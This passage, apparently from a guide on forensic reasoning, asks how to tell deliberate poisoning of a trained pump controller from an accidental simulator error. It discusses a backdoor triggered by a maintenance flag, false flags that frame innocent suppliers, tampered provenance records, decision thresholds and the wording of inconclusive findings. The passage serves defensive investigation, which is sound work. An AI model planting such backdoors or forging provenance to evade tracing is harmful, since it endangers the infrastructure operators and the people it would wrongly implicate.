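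Swedish investigators faced this problem after a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, dragged its anchor across two data cables in the Baltic in November 2024. Jonas Bäckstrand, who chaired the investigation, says in Maritime Danmark's *Ingen beviser mod Yi Peng 3* that much points to an accident, and that anyone dragging an anchor across cables deliberately would try to limit the chance of discovery.

A saboteur can make a backdoor look like an accident, but this point can turn into an argument for sabotage that no evidence could refute. Suppose 95% of real accidents look like accidents and a saboteur achieves the same appearance 60% of the time, both assumed figures. The likelihood ratio for sabotage over accident, given an innocent appearance, is then 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. An innocent appearance is therefore slight evidence of an accident and should not be counted as evidence of sabotage.

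Several errors that all make the same failure more likely can be stronger evidence of intent than one. If five independent slips in a simulator each had an even chance of making an overflow more or less likely, all five would make it more likely only one time in 32. An investigator should first check that the errors are independent, since an engineer who used one outdated data sheet could have copied five wrong numbers from it. It also helps to look at the engineer's other projects, because a unit error by somebody who often confuses units is probably another accident.

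### False flags

A false flag is evidence that an attacker arranges so that investigators blame someone else. Shan and colleagues list false flags as a limitation of their tracing method, because an attacker could use them to frame an innocent supplier. They expect this to be harder than an ordinary attack on a finished model, since the attacker would need access to the training data, but they did not test how well false flags work.

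The researchers recommend that nobody assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person confirm the result before any lasting decision. The records also have to resist tampering, which the researchers list as an open problem. If an attacker can relabel forged rows as another utility's data, even a perfect trace to those rows would lead investigators to blame the wrong utility.

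A trace can flag innocent records even when it is done honestly. When Shan and colleagues tested their method against attackers who tried to defeat it, precision fell to about 94% in some cases. At that rate, about 60 of every 1,000 flagged records would be innocent, so a utility with a dozen flagged records may have done nothing wrong.

For the pumping station, it is sensible to require at least one piece of evidence that the suspected forger could not have written. Hourly hashes held by an outside party would qualify, and building-entry records or a backup from before the dispute might too. The investigator should also calculate the likelihood ratio for guilt against a frame-up, as well as against an accident. An insider's name in a comment, a familiar coding style or a time zone that fits the suspect may be just as likely if the suspect was framed as if the suspect is guilty.

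### How much proof each decision needs

Operators don't have to wait for a verdict on intent before they repair the plant. If A is the cost of acting when the suspicion is false and B is the cost of failing to act when it is true, acting is worthwhile when

p / (1 − p) > A / B,

where p is the probability that the suspicion is true. The encyclopedia traces the use of decision theory for standards of proof to papers from 1968 and 1969. The costs in the following examples are assumed.

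Replacing the simulator and retraining might cost $50,000 if it proves unnecessary, while keeping a poisoned simulator might lead to $5 million of damage. Odds of 1 to 100 that the simulator is poisoned are therefore enough to justify replacing it. In the worked case, the odds after the flag test are 1 to 50, which is above that threshold. The operator should act at even lower odds, because an accidental simulator error would require the same repair.

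Withdrawing the controller from 200 stations costs more. If a needless withdrawal costs $4 million and leaving a planted backdoor in service costs $20 million, withdrawal is justified when the odds of a planted backdoor are above 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. The even odds after the replay audit exceed that threshold. The operator could describe the withdrawal as a precaution to avoid accusing anyone.

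An accusation needs much stronger evidence. If wrongly accusing somebody is ten times as bad as failing to accuse the culprit, the threshold is odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The evidence must meet that threshold for the named person's guilt as well as for the poisoning. With the corrected odds of 10 to 1 for poisoning, and an assumed 60% chance that a particular engineer was responsible if it was poisoning, the probability that the engineer did it is 0.91 × 0.60, or about 55%, which is well below the threshold.

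Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, so 55% might seem to be enough for a lawsuit. Criminal courts require much stricter proof, beyond reasonable doubt. But only a minority of legal scholars support using probabilities to decide trials, and even a high probability may not justify a verdict. If nine of the ten people who could change the simulator worked for the vendor, that alone might suggest a 90% chance that the culprit did too, without any evidence of what any of the nine did. Philosophers call this naked statistical evidence, and many think a court should not convict on it.

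Separate bodies can apply different standards. The Associated Press (2025) reports that in Sweden the accident authority investigated the cable damage, while prosecutors could continue their own inquiry. A utility can divide the work the same way, so that engineers can publish what they need for the repair without having to prove a crime, and people who made honest mistakes have less reason to hide them.

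### Reporting an inconclusive finding

Readers can easily take half of an inconclusive finding for the whole, as coverage of the Swedish report shows. The Associated Press wrote that the authorities had found no evidence of intentional damage, while The Record's headline was *Sweden concludes that it cannot rule out sabotage over subsea cable break*. Both were accurate, since the authority itself said that the question of intent "cannot be determined with certainty" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The investigators had limited information. China led the inquiry, and The Record reports that the Swedish visit to the ship took place under time pressure.

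An inconclusive report on a controller should therefore give both halves in the same paragraph and name the evidence that is missing. Suppose the pump vendor had handed over its training log but refused to supply the compiled simulator, which would leave the worked case at even odds. The finding could read:

> The deployed controller starts every pump when the maintenance flag is on, as it did in all 1,000 of our replays. The training log shows commands that the simulator did not carry out, and the vendor has not explained them. Deliberate poisoning and an unintended simulator error could both account for these results, and we cannot say which is more likely on the evidence we have. Comparing the compiled simulator with the reviewed source might settle the question, but the vendor did not give us the compiled simulator. We make no finding about whether anyone intended the failure or who was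 responsible. Under either explanation, the operator should not use this controller or any other trained in the same simulator.

"We found no evidence of sabotage" would be a poor substitute for the second paragraph, because readers could not tell whether the investigators had examined the simulator and found it clean or had never seen it. "Consistent with an attack" would also be a poor substitute, because the same results are consistent with a bug. If the investigators give odds, they should state the assumed prior beside them, so readers who disagree with that prior can redo the calculation.
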